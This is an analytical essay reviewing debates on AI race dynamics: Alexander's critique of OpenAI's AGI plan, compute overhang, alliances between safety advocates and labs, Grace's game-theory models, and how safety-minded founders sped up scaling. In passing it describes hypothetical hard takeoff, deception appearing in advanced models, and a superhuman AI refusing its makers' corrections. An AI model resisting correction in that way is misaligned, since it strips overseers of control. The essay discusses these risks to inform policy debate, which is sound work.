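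This is a strong reply to the race argument, which is worthless without a lead, but it also creates a problem for the rest of his case. If several companies could match OpenAI within months, perhaps they were nearly there already, and OpenAI brought AI forward by months rather than years. Google's PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world at one point, and Google had not released it as a product. Alexander's case requires OpenAI to have been influential enough to have taken many years from researchers but too weak to stay ahead. Both could be true if its main effect was to show others what was worth building, which would speed them up and shrink its lead.

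Alexander judged the relative value of late years from conversations with alignment researchers who were already busy with existing models. They could probably do better work with more advanced models, but would prefer to understand the current generation before the next arrived. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Christiano disagreed. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once people had systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those would show problems such as deception in an interesting form. Alexander's reply is moderately strong. It shows that early years had become useful, but the trade depends on how useful they are compared with late ones, and a few conversations can't settle that.

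Alexander said least about the compute argument, which holds that early research uses up the easy improvements that might otherwise let a later AI improve suddenly. Readers noticed this, and one asked whether the argument wasn't actually quite good. A reader also told him that he didn't need to guess at it, because Altman had made a similar point about compute overhang in a footnote.

Christiano made a stronger argument of the same kind about money. He wrote that slowing the growth of AI training budgets now would make them grow faster later, from a lower starting point. He thought the world would be much safer if training the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He didn't explain why, but a company already spending $10 billion would find it harder to multiply its budget by ten quickly.

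Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, warned in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that a merely plausible argument is not a good enough reason to advance capabilities, and that doing so causes more harm than it appears to. People who debated the subject on LessWrong suggested that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway, and if closing it early doesn't lead to more spending and more discoveries afterward. ChatGPT plainly fails the second condition, because its launch brought a rush of new money into AI. This doesn't refute the compute argument, but it does make it hard to use in defense of the launch.

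On the fire alarm, Alexander replied that a government might ignore an AI crisis or make it worse. The best development so far is a fairly modest one, an open letter that he reported on in 2026 in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He thought the letter put the frontier companies, effective altruists and the more extreme advocates of a pause "sort of kind of on the same side." He was pleased, but he expected doubters to say that a letter with no specific commitments was worthless.

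His last objection, probably his best, applies to all three arguments. Each depends on three things going right later: the companies now racing must become model citizens when the stakes are highest, they must spend their lead on safety instead of lucrative products, and the government must respond sensibly. If each has an independent 60 percent chance, all three happen only about one time in five, and the time already used up is gone either way.

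### Soares's comments on the draft

Altman had shown the statement to several critics before publishing it. One was Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence before any of these companies existed. Soares published much of the draft, alongside his notes and the final wording, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He added blunter versions of some notes because he suspected he had been too polite.

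Like Alexander, he approved of much of what he read. He wrote "hooray" beside the promise to treat the risks as existential, and he thought it "really cool" that OpenAI's Charter had a clause about helping a competitor instead of racing it. But he doubted that OpenAI would do what it said, and in one of the blunter notes he wrote that the company looked likely "to get everyone killed."

Soares rejected gradual release itself, whereas Alexander had mostly complained that OpenAI wasn't practicing it. Soares expected a sharp change when AI becomes able to improve itself, and he didn't think releasing weak systems first would smooth it out. He told Altman that continuous deployment looked like a "rationalization for continuing to do the fun/cool work" of advancing capabilities. A company that waited ten years between releases would pass Alexander's test, but Soares would still object. They agreed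 more closely on how much safety work there was to do. Soares thought that if capabilities research stopped immediately, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on.

The two versions also show what a private comment could achieve. Altman's draft said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" having only one shot to get it right. Soares objected, and the final version says "minimize." He also warned that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment, and the final version adds a sentence on the importance of safety progress gaining on capabilities. But when he asked Altman to clarify a vague promise that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits, Altman added only the words "around continuous deployment," which if anything made the promise narrower. Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences to accommodate more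 points of view but had not changed his mind on the important disagreements.

Other readers had similar suspicions about the footnote. One, commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, could imagine a short timeline making coordination easier, but only if the company was really trying to coordinate. To this commenter, ChatGPT seemed to have shortened the timeline and made coordination harder. The commenter would not have been surprised if the argument was a justification for something Altman wanted to do anyway.

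### The defense of OpenAI

Some people who were at least as frightened as Alexander defended OpenAI. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at about 20 percent. He had helped found several organizations that work on such risks, and he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He still thought OpenAI had made the world safer on balance. In his view, its useful but visibly flawed products had let the public discuss AI as something concrete, and the company had behaved about as its announcements had led him to expect.

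Critch worried that critics were singling out OpenAI because its products and opinions were easy to find. He thought other companies would learn from this to say less, leaving the public less informed about the danger. Alexander's essay is open to this criticism, since he criticized OpenAI much more harshly for publishing a plan than he criticized companies that had published none.

One reply to Critch was that the first good chatbot would have scared the public no matter who released it. OpenAI deserves credit for the alarm only if the alarm came at an earlier stage of AI development than it otherwise would have, but the company does bear responsibility for the extra competition. Another participant guessed that Google was only about six months from releasing its own chatbot, which would reduce both the credit and the blame. The same person also thought a slower series of releases might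 not have alarmed anybody.

A better defense from the same discussion directly challenges the idea of burning timeline. It holds that what matters is the time between when researchers can make real progress and when AGI arrives. Before capable language models, the argument goes, much alignment research rested on wrong guesses about what AI would be like, so another decade of it would have been worth little. OpenAI may have brought AGI closer, but it also let the useful work start earlier. If both dates moved up by five years, researchers lost no useful time.

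Whether that happened depends on what limits AI progress. If progress mostly depends on cheaper computers, AGI arrives on about the same date whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's early models give researchers more to study. If it mostly depends on ideas and on someone willing to bet on them, each advance also brings AGI closer. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. The defense also applies only to research. Legislators and treaty negotiators can make progress without a good model to experiment on, so they lose useful time if AGI comes sooner.

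The researcher who told Alexander that acceleration had made sense five years earlier more or less accepted this defense for around 2018. The defense is weaker for 2023, when researchers already had more models than they could properly study.

### Cynicism, FTX and a thank-you

Alexander took seriously the possibility that none of this reasoning influenced OpenAI's behavior. It might be a normal corporation that wanted to make money and published a nice statement to defuse criticism. He also quoted the writer Brian Chau's more cynical theory that warning that its product might take over the world makes a company sound both modest and exciting, while calling itself exciting would be obvious boasting.

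Alexander wasn't sure whether this was too cynical. In OpenAI's favor, it had talked about safety since it was founded. But the people worried about alignment in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. They planned to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, and the founding of OpenAI wrecked that plan. Alexander thought the company had never given a good explanation, and without one he was tempted to conclude that its leaders were just the kind of people who would do that. He wrote that he hated this conclusion because people at OpenAI had been very nice to him.

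Alexander had trusted nice people before, at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where many of the staff were likable and, he believed, sincere. FTX had collapsed four months earlier, ruining the reputation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give his fortune to good causes. Nobody in Alexander's circle had known about the fraud, but everyone had known of FTX's reputation for sketchy, cutthroat behavior.

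Alexander wrote down the rule he wished he had followed. It applies when a man named Sam, whom you are inclined to like because he has praised your blog, founds a company worth billions that claims to be saving the world. Everyone there is kind and says the right things, but the company is aggressive and seems to cut ethical corners, and some of your more perceptive friends get a bad feeling about it. The rule is to consider that the company's leaders may be lying, or that they may be "not as smart as they think they are" and will lose control of their plan before they reach the part that does good.

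The second possibility in the rule is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to be a villain, and it matches Alexander's worry about the race argument. The first has less support, since FTX hid its fraud while OpenAI raced in public, and Sam Bankman-Fried's conduct is not much evidence about Sam Altman's. But Alexander was right to discount personal kindness. A reader who had worked at a famous hospital described conscientious, funny colleagues in an institution that treated outsiders ruthlessly and protected staff who had harmed patients.

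Alexander still advised people to thank OpenAI "profusely" and hope that it was telling the truth. One reader was baffled that an essay full of reasons for distrust could end by calling the statement an encouraging sign, but Alexander's position is more consistent than that suggests. OpenAI had volunteered promises it didn't have to make. People could welcome those promises, offer to help carry them out and hold the company to them, without liking OpenAI and while preparing for it to betray them. He hoped other companies would follow if OpenAI went first.

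Alexander also wanted the promises to be more precise. On the Charter clause about helping a competitor, he asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance of success, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious. He suggested that OpenAI announce in advance exactly what would trigger each commitment and what it would then do, so that nobody could change the criteria later. He compared this to ExxonMobil signing a binding promise to change its ways when warming passed 1.5 degrees, which he thought would still be a little strange but would at least mean something. He then left himself a reminder, dated March 1, 2024, to check whether anything had come of it.

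## Whether safety advocates should oppose the companies or work with them

When Alexander advised people to thank OpenAI while preparing for it to betray them, he assumed that safety advocates wanted to stay on speaking terms with the company. He had explained why they might want to seven months earlier, in the August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. The post addresses the question readers asked him most often about AI safety, which was why people who feared AI didn't fight the companies building it, as environmentalists fight oil companies.

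To show how odd it was that AI safety and capabilities researchers mixed socially, Scott Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. The hostility he had in mind was mild and legal. Safety advocates could glare a little at a friend who took a capabilities job, or they could press for regulation. Some would hope for wise rules, while others would settle for burdensome ones, like the American restrictions that, in his view, had effectively stopped nuclear power.

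### The case for an alliance

Alexander's first objection was that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that responded to it. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders might listen and whose employees might grumble and quit. If those three slowed down, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety.

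Scott Alexander asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if they took time and money. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible."

Regulation could slow everybody at once, at least within one country. Alexander imagined a coalition of labor unions, civil libertarians, anti-tech conservatives and people worried about biased algorithms. He also considered letting three big companies have AGI research to themselves if they worked slowly and carefully. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated this idea, but he would accept it if nothing else worked. He thought the biggest obstacle was China, because American rules would not bind it.

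Alexander thought the argument for turning on the companies was "pretty slim, actually," and he listed what safety advocates would lose by doing so. The companies funded safety teams that did good work, and they gave those teams access to the latest models. Safety research also needed to recruit students, academics and open-source programmers, who were neutral or friendly toward it. If the safety movement tried to stop AI research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Finally, the companies might agree to temporary measures. One team was already asking them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

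### Varying the dates

Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates 2040 and 2044. He added that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that the extra thirty years might produce alignment methods so good that even skeptics would pay attention. He didn't pursue this possibility, but it could reverse his conclusion.

Suppose the chance that researchers have found a working method grows in proportion to the years they have had since 2022. They get 18 years if OpenAI finishes in 2040, and 22 if Facebook finishes in 2044. The delay is then worthwhile only if Facebook is at least 82 percent (18 divided by 22) as likely as OpenAI to use what the researchers find. If OpenAI would instead finish in 2030 and Facebook in 2060, the researchers get 8 years or 38, and Facebook needs to be only 21 percent as likely.

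| OpenAI finishes in | Facebook finishes in | Years of research | How likely Facebook must be to use the method, relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2044 | 18 or 22 | 82% |
| 2030 | 2034 | 8 or 12 | 67% |
| 2040 | 2070 | 18 or 48 | 38% |
| 2030 | 2060 | 8 or 38 | 21% |

Alexander's second pair of dates changes both the deadline and the length of the delay, and the middle rows separate the two effects. An earlier deadline makes a four-year delay more valuable, but the length of the delay matters more. Someone who thinks Facebook is half as likely as OpenAI to use a safety method should prefer OpenAI in the first two rows and Facebook in the last two.

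The calculation is crude. It leaves out Alexander's point that better methods might win over skeptics, another reason to want a long delay, and it treats Facebook's date as fixed. If Facebook was mostly copying OpenAI, slowing OpenAI would slow Facebook too. If Facebook was working independently and six months behind, shaming OpenAI would gain researchers at most six months, and would be worthwhile only if Facebook were at least 97 percent as likely as OpenAI to use their work. Alexander's case for cooperation is therefore strongest if the careless companies are close behind the careful ones and don't depend on them. In 2023 he did argue that OpenAI's rivals kept catching up within months, but he attributed this partly to OpenAI having moved everyone forward.

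### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, replied at length that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but she thought the first guess should be "probably." She complained of a double standard among her colleagues, who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence of perfect goodness but dismissed slowing AI down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

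She thought they were picturing either terrorism or a miraculous world government. Other options included persuading funders to support different research, agreeing on when companies should pause, restricting the supply of compute, and publishing less. Restraint was not unusual. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning, and she knew of no treaty between them. These cases are good evidence that people can hold back a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they can hold back one that large companies already sell.

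In worrying about losing the lead, Alexander treats AI as an arms race. Grace tested this view with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If neither builds, both get zero. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. The table shows one player's average result.

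| Chance that building destroys everything | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

A player does best to build regardless of what its rival does if there is no danger, and never to build if doom is certain. At a 50 percent chance of doom, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who can talk to each other have a good chance of both holding off. With these payoffs, copying is best whenever the chance of doom is between 45 and 90 percent.

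Alexander's 2023 estimate of about 20 percent is below the 45 percent threshold, which would seem to make it an arms race. But Grace stressed that she had invented her numbers, and extinction is surely worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and someone with Alexander's estimate should hold off as long as the rival does.

That still doesn't help with a rival who is already building. For this case Grace made a spreadsheet in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In her example, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. If you work only on safety, your chance of finishing first drops from 50 percent to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival. Working only on safety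 still comes out ahead in the spreadsheet, because making the rival's AGI half safe is worth more than a chance of finishing first with unsafe AGI.

The result depends heavily on that half. If the rival ignores your research, as Alexander feared Facebook would, you have given up the race for nothing. Alexander and Grace therefore disagree less about game theory than about how much of others' safety research a careless company would use, and neither had data on that.

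Grace also objected to the idea that pushing for caution was "defecting" against the companies. In game theory, to defect is to betray a partner for your own gain. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think AI is dangerous, so she saw asking them to be careful as cooperative. She added that they had no moral right to endanger everyone. If the companies might retaliate, she argued, safety advocates should say that they fear punishment, not that they owe loyalty. She compared the talk of defection to describing every evening spent with friends as "cheating on my partner" until the partner starts to feel hurt.

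This is a good answer to the moral part of Alexander's argument, but a company that feels betrayed can take away a safety team's computers even if the feeling is unfair. The threat to recruitment is harder to judge. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quoted, expected that a push for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites." Grace had found that the median researcher she surveyed gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, so AI researchers may be friendlier to safety advocates than Byrnes expected. But researchers who want more safety research can still resent anyone who tries to slow their own work.

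Grace also questioned the word "we." She argued that even if safety researchers can't risk a quarrel with the companies, plenty of people outside their community also don't want to die, and some of them could campaign instead.

### Why the two camps share a community

Alexander explained the friendship between safety advocates and the companies mostly by its history and advantages. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* offered another reason, that the two camps want almost the same thing. Both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building it, though most people outside the community would question some part of that. The two camps mainly disagree about how hard AGI will be to align.

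In this account, AI safety researchers resemble the environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, by removing sulfur from coal smoke or building pipelines that leak less. It would not be surprising if one of these environmentalists founded a fracking company. The more influential environmentalists want abundant energy from other sources. AI Impacts wished AI had more people like them, who would work directly on disease or energy and refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable.

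In October 2023, Alexander wrote that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could help, but someone who expects that future without AI will not want to stop AI development permanently.

Working closely with the companies can also discourage criticism, a drawback that Alexander did not list. The forum user akash argued in *akash s shortform* that too few people criticize the companies because criticism helps everyone but rarely helps the critic. The companies have a lot of "soft power" in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many people who enter AI safety hope to work for one. Alexander counted safety jobs as a benefit of the alliance, and they do benefit research, but they also give the people best qualified to notice a broken promise a reason to keep quiet about it.

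### Whether the essay contradicts his attack on OpenAI

Alexander was unhappy with how people used the essay. In September 2022, he said he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions, a remark preserved in a third-party index of his blog. Grace had just discussed the essay in an interview billed as "contra" him, and he wasn't sure that she disagreed. Six months later, in *Open Thread 268*, he complained that people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI. "I'm not against it," he wrote. He had been trying to get past essays that told everyone to slow AI down without saying how.

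This is only partly convincing. Alexander does survey several options in the essay, but he weighs keeping an alliance against betraying it and finds almost nothing to say for betrayal, so he has taken a side. Readers could reasonably conclude that he opposed a campaign against the companies, but not that he opposed every way of slowing AI, since he spent a good part of the essay looking for one that might work.

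The essay came up again in November 2024, after a congressional commission endorsed racing China to AGI. On *Ben_West's Quick takes* (West, 2021), a running page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West wrote that he used to think it silly to worry that talk about AI's power might start an arms race. He had assumed that defense leaders would never listen to "some random internet charity nerds," but now they were listening. A commenter called AGB recalled that many effective altruists had argued before ChatGPT that America needed to beat China, and gave Alexander's essay as an example. AGB thought an ordinary policy adviser could read it and end up agreeing with the commission.

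West replied that this did not match his experience. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, pointed out that Alexander had conceded a treaty might be easier than solving alignment, although a politician could miss the implication. Nobody in the thread showed that the commission had read the essay, so AGB's comment is better evidence of what effective altruists used to think than of any effect Alexander had.

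Others changed their minds sooner. Alexander had linked to an essay called *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, whose author wrote a year later that people used to reject the idea for some good reasons and many that now "looked pretty dumb." The author also had second thoughts about the essay, and preferred requiring developers to be able to interpret new systems to a reasonable degree.

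Alexander addressed mostly different questions in his essays of 2022 and 2023. He first asked whether safety advocates should make enemies of the companies, and a year later whether OpenAI had good reasons for moving so fast. He decided that it did not. A person can consistently think that a company is behaving badly and that a campaign to shame it would help someone worse. In 2023 Alexander recommended welcoming OpenAI's promises and holding the company to them, which is close to his advice in 2022.

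But the second essay weakens a premise of the first. In 2022 Alexander trusted OpenAI to use alignment methods even when they were expensive. In 2023 he suspected that it might never get around to being careful. Suppose he had first thought OpenAI 90 percent likely to use a good method and Facebook 45 percent likely, or half as likely as OpenAI. If he then lowered OpenAI to 50 percent, Facebook would be 90 percent as likely as OpenAI, above the 82 percent needed to favor Facebook even in his original choice between 2040 and 2044. Safety advocates have less reason to protect a careful company's lead when it differs less from a careless one. The other benefits of the alliance, such as access to models, would remain.

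### The argument with Rob Bensinger

In April 2026 Alexander had to defend the alliance against criticism from Rob Bensinger, who has worked for 13 years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Nate Soares ran. When someone asked Bensinger on X what effective altruists had done wrong about AI, he answered that they had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading companies "burning the commons." He usually doubted such blame, because somebody else might have done the same thing, but he thought effective altruists had an unusual combination of traits and would have been hard to replace.

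Most of his post was about honesty. Bensinger accused effective altruists of calculating how their words would be received when they should just report what they believed. He attributed three attitudes to Dario Amodei and a group around Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and had already changed its name to Coefficient Giving:

- They expect vastly superhuman AI soon, but consider it unscientific to speculate about dangers that nobody can observe yet.
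- They assume that alignment is under control until someone proves otherwise, and that governments can't coordinate until someone proves they can.
- They play down their fears to gain influence for later.

Bensinger argued that engineers have to show that a bridge is safe, rather than the public having to prove that it will fall. He thought ordinary scientists would have blurted out their worries and ordinary citizens would have said "Ban it!" He also thought governments were quick to ban things and had often coordinated to ban technologies much less dangerous than superintelligence.

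Alexander replied that this was untrue and bad strategy. Apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, he had not seen effective altruists lie much or hide their views. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had put the chance of doom at 50 percent and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause. Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly." Alexander thought Bensinger's real complaint was that these people believed some strategy other than a pause might work, which was an honest disagreement. He also doubted that any government had ever competently banned something as valuable and far advanced as AI.

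Alexander then accused MIRI of having helped the companies itself. He wrote that it had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Altman and Musk interested in AI. If Bensinger's side had prevailed, he argued, Anthropic would not exist and no safety-minded people would have joined the companies. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and their alignment teams would do little more than stop chatbots from swearing. In exchange, the world would have gained a couple of years, which Alexander considered "pointless." He argued that the time between people recognizing the danger and its arrival is what matters, and that a delay would push both back equally. He wanted to support the campaign for a pause, but worried that its leaders would use his help for "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman built AGI anyway.

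Bensinger answered that he thought effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, at about 55 percent, and that he should have said so. He also apologized for treating several groups as if they shared the same views. But he stood by the complaint about candor. Amodei had given his 25 percent figure when asked in an on-stage interview. Anthropic had put no urgent warning on its front page, and Bensinger thought a company that endangers everyone should be raising the loudest possible alarm. He denied that MIRI had sped AI up on balance, and asked how criticizing Amodei could count as sabotage when Amodei had publicly criticized MIRI's views. Years earlier, people had told MIRI to support OpenAI because Hassabis was untrustworthy, and Bensinger concluded from this that a company can be slightly better than its rivals and still not be good enough.

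Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who knows many of the people involved, thought Alexander and Bensinger were both badly wrong about who believed what. He said Open Philanthropy's researchers had worried about superintelligence in detail for years, whereas Amodei put the risk from misaligned AI below 5 percent, which Shlegeris found indefensible. So Bensinger's description partly fit Anthropic's leaders but hardly fit Open Philanthropy's researchers. Shlegeris also rejected the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. Alexander withdrew that accusation and narrowed his complaint to PauseAI (a protest group), Bensinger himself and perhaps MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

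Alexander stood by the case for an alliance. He described Amodei as somewhere between a friend, an "ally-of-convenience" and a negotiating partner. Amodei might become a full ally if events proved the safety advocates right, or an enemy "if we pre-emptively alienate him." This applies the 2022 argument to one person. It makes sense if criticism would drive Amodei away, but Alexander gave no example of a company becoming less careful because someone criticized it.

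His claim about the pointless years is also weaker than it looks, because a delay gains nothing only if public alarm depends entirely on how capable AI is. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued that people can prepare for a slowdown before the public wants one. He pointed to more than 200 people worried about AI risk who had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from within. They could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for members of Congress and explained the danger to every kind of audience. Some of them have presumably made the companies' models safer, which counts against Habryka's alternative. But there was plenty of other work for them. One participant, who briefs officials in Europe, estimated that about 88 percent of the policymakers they dealt with had never discussed the risk.

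## Whether founding safety-minded companies sped up the race

Alexander objected to OpenAI days after Musk and Altman announced it in December 2015. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) replied to an interview in which they told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs rather than one, and that anyone would be free to use their work. When Levy asked whether that would help Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs together could stop the occasional bad actor.

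### The first objection

Alexander began with a story set in 1920 about people who fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts, but a small mistake in building it will blow up a hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they mail the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

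Alexander thought it was a mistake to worry about Dr. Evil controlling the first superintelligence, because it would be better news than he expected if anyone could control it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves time. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a head start. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

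Alexander agreed that openness could stop one owner of AI from gaining too much power, but only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. He feared a "hard takeoff," in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suggested that the basic principles of intelligence may be the hard part, and the rest mostly a matter of adding neurons. He added that the owners could not count on fixing their mistakes later. If Google Maps directs someone off a cliff, Google patches the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not accept the patch.

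He was less convincing about concentrated power. He considered a monopoly, growing inequality and a company strong enough to overthrow the government, and decided that none of them was remotely as bad as extinction. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government but could live with Google taking over the world. Many people could not accept that outcome. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described a split among AI safety researchers and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

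In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied directly to Alexander. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to require large computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral would need a lot of money as well as the plans. Hibbard's expectation has held up well, since only a handful of companies can now afford to train a frontier model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence Alexander had relied on, took a position between the two. According to O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but openness about source code and science could make the competition so tight that a developer could not take precautions and still win.

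The essay also reached OpenAI. Somebody sent Musk a link and asked for his counterarguments. On January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, emailed a summary of the argument to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that "it's totally OK to not share the science" (Fortune, 2024), and Musk answered, "Yup."

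Within three weeks, OpenAI's leaders had privately conceded that much of Alexander's point about openness would apply at some later date. They kept publishing for years. In 2022 a critic compared the company to a Manhattan Project scientist who fears that Hitler will get the bomb first and sends his centrifuge designs to Germany.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman argued that however dangerous DeepMind was by itself, it became more dangerous once it had a credible rival. Secrecy would not have answered this objection. The same objection was Alexander's main complaint in 2023, when he accused OpenAI's founders of wrecking a plan to let DeepMind go slowly.

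But at the end of the 2015 essay he had reported, after talking to people in the field, that competition was already heating up and that various Dr. Amorals were moving faster than anyone had expected. He guessed that OpenAI might be "an act of desperation" by people trying to get ahead of them. If that was right, OpenAI did not start the race, though it may have sped it up. The plan to leave everything to DeepMind had also never bound the chipmakers, universities and big technology companies, most of which had probably never heard of it.

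### What would count as evidence

People who say that safety-minded founders sped up the race may mean that AI arrived sooner than it would have without their companies, or that several developers are now close together where one would have been far ahead. Either could be true without the other. A single company with no rivals might have moved just as fast, and many companies might have competed to build a technology that was coming anyway.

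In both cases, the comparison is with a world that lacks the companies but still has the people who joined them. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk's account of competing with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind to recruit Sutskever, who "went back and forth" before choosing OpenAI. Musk called this "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful." Without OpenAI, Sutskever would presumably have worked for Google, which owned DeepMind, and Google might have built large language models sooner than it did.

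Nobody can observe that world, but it is possible to compare what OpenAI's rivals were doing before and after they saw its results. If a rival was already building the same thing, OpenAI saved it little time. If the rival then switched from other work, or its managers agreed to fund work they had previously refused to pay for, OpenAI probably sped it up.

### How scaling spread from OpenAI

The most detailed account of this kind is Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers at all three companies did much of the work that advanced AI over the past decade and described it as safety work.

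Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI were training AIs to control characters in virtual worlds. One team was building a huge game world called Gaia, in which AIs would hunt and eat one another and, the team hoped, become intelligent. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI in late 2019. He knew OpenAI had unreleased language models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so explicitly, but he told his new colleagues they needed to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had expected the method to fail, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

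This is good evidence that OpenAI changed what DeepMind was doing, because DeepMind had been doing something else. It is weaker evidence about how much sooner that change came, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind would surely have noticed it even if Irving had stayed where he was.

People who later founded Anthropic did most of the scaling work at OpenAI. Alec Radford and Sutskever had built GPT-1, but Dario Amodei led the push to make its successors much larger. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences," so that people could train it with feedback. According to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, researchers at the time considered a model large if it took a few dozen chips to train. Amodei wanted to use ten thousand at once for GPT-3. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more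 gradually, but Altman, Sutskever and Brockman supported him.

Hao also describes how scaling helped OpenAI fund further scaling. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, but the company's game-playing AI and robot hand had not impressed Bill Gates. He wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which impressed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then supplied the ten thousand chips. If the safety researchers had stopped at GPT-1, OpenAI might not have had the money or the machines for GPT-3.

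In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic also published, with colleagues, a paper on scaling laws, from which everyone else could learn what results to expect for their money. Ngo at first cited this as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold anything back. He withdrew the charge after one reader replied that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. The correction matters more for Amodei's reputation than for the paper's effect on the race, since competitors still read it.

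The safety technique, RLHF, also made the models easier to sell. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. But Ngo points to OpenAI's own tests, in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model over a hundred times larger, trained only on good examples. Another researcher objected that the smaller model had been trained to please those same raters, and Ngo conceded that this could shrink the advantage a lot. Even a much smaller advantage would still be commercially valuable.

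ChatGPT had the largest effect on rivals' spending. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model. Hao reports that Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red." Meta's researchers had asked for similar resources and also been turned down. In a 2023 comment on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one effective altruist called ChatGPT "a very compelling proof-of-concept to pour money into AI." According to figures Ngo cites, investment in AI made up 39 percent of America's real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025.

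Google had the inventors of the underlying technology, the computers and a senior executive asking for permission, but it did not commit until a competitor's product embarrassed it. This is hard to explain if OpenAI made no difference.

### What might have happened anyway

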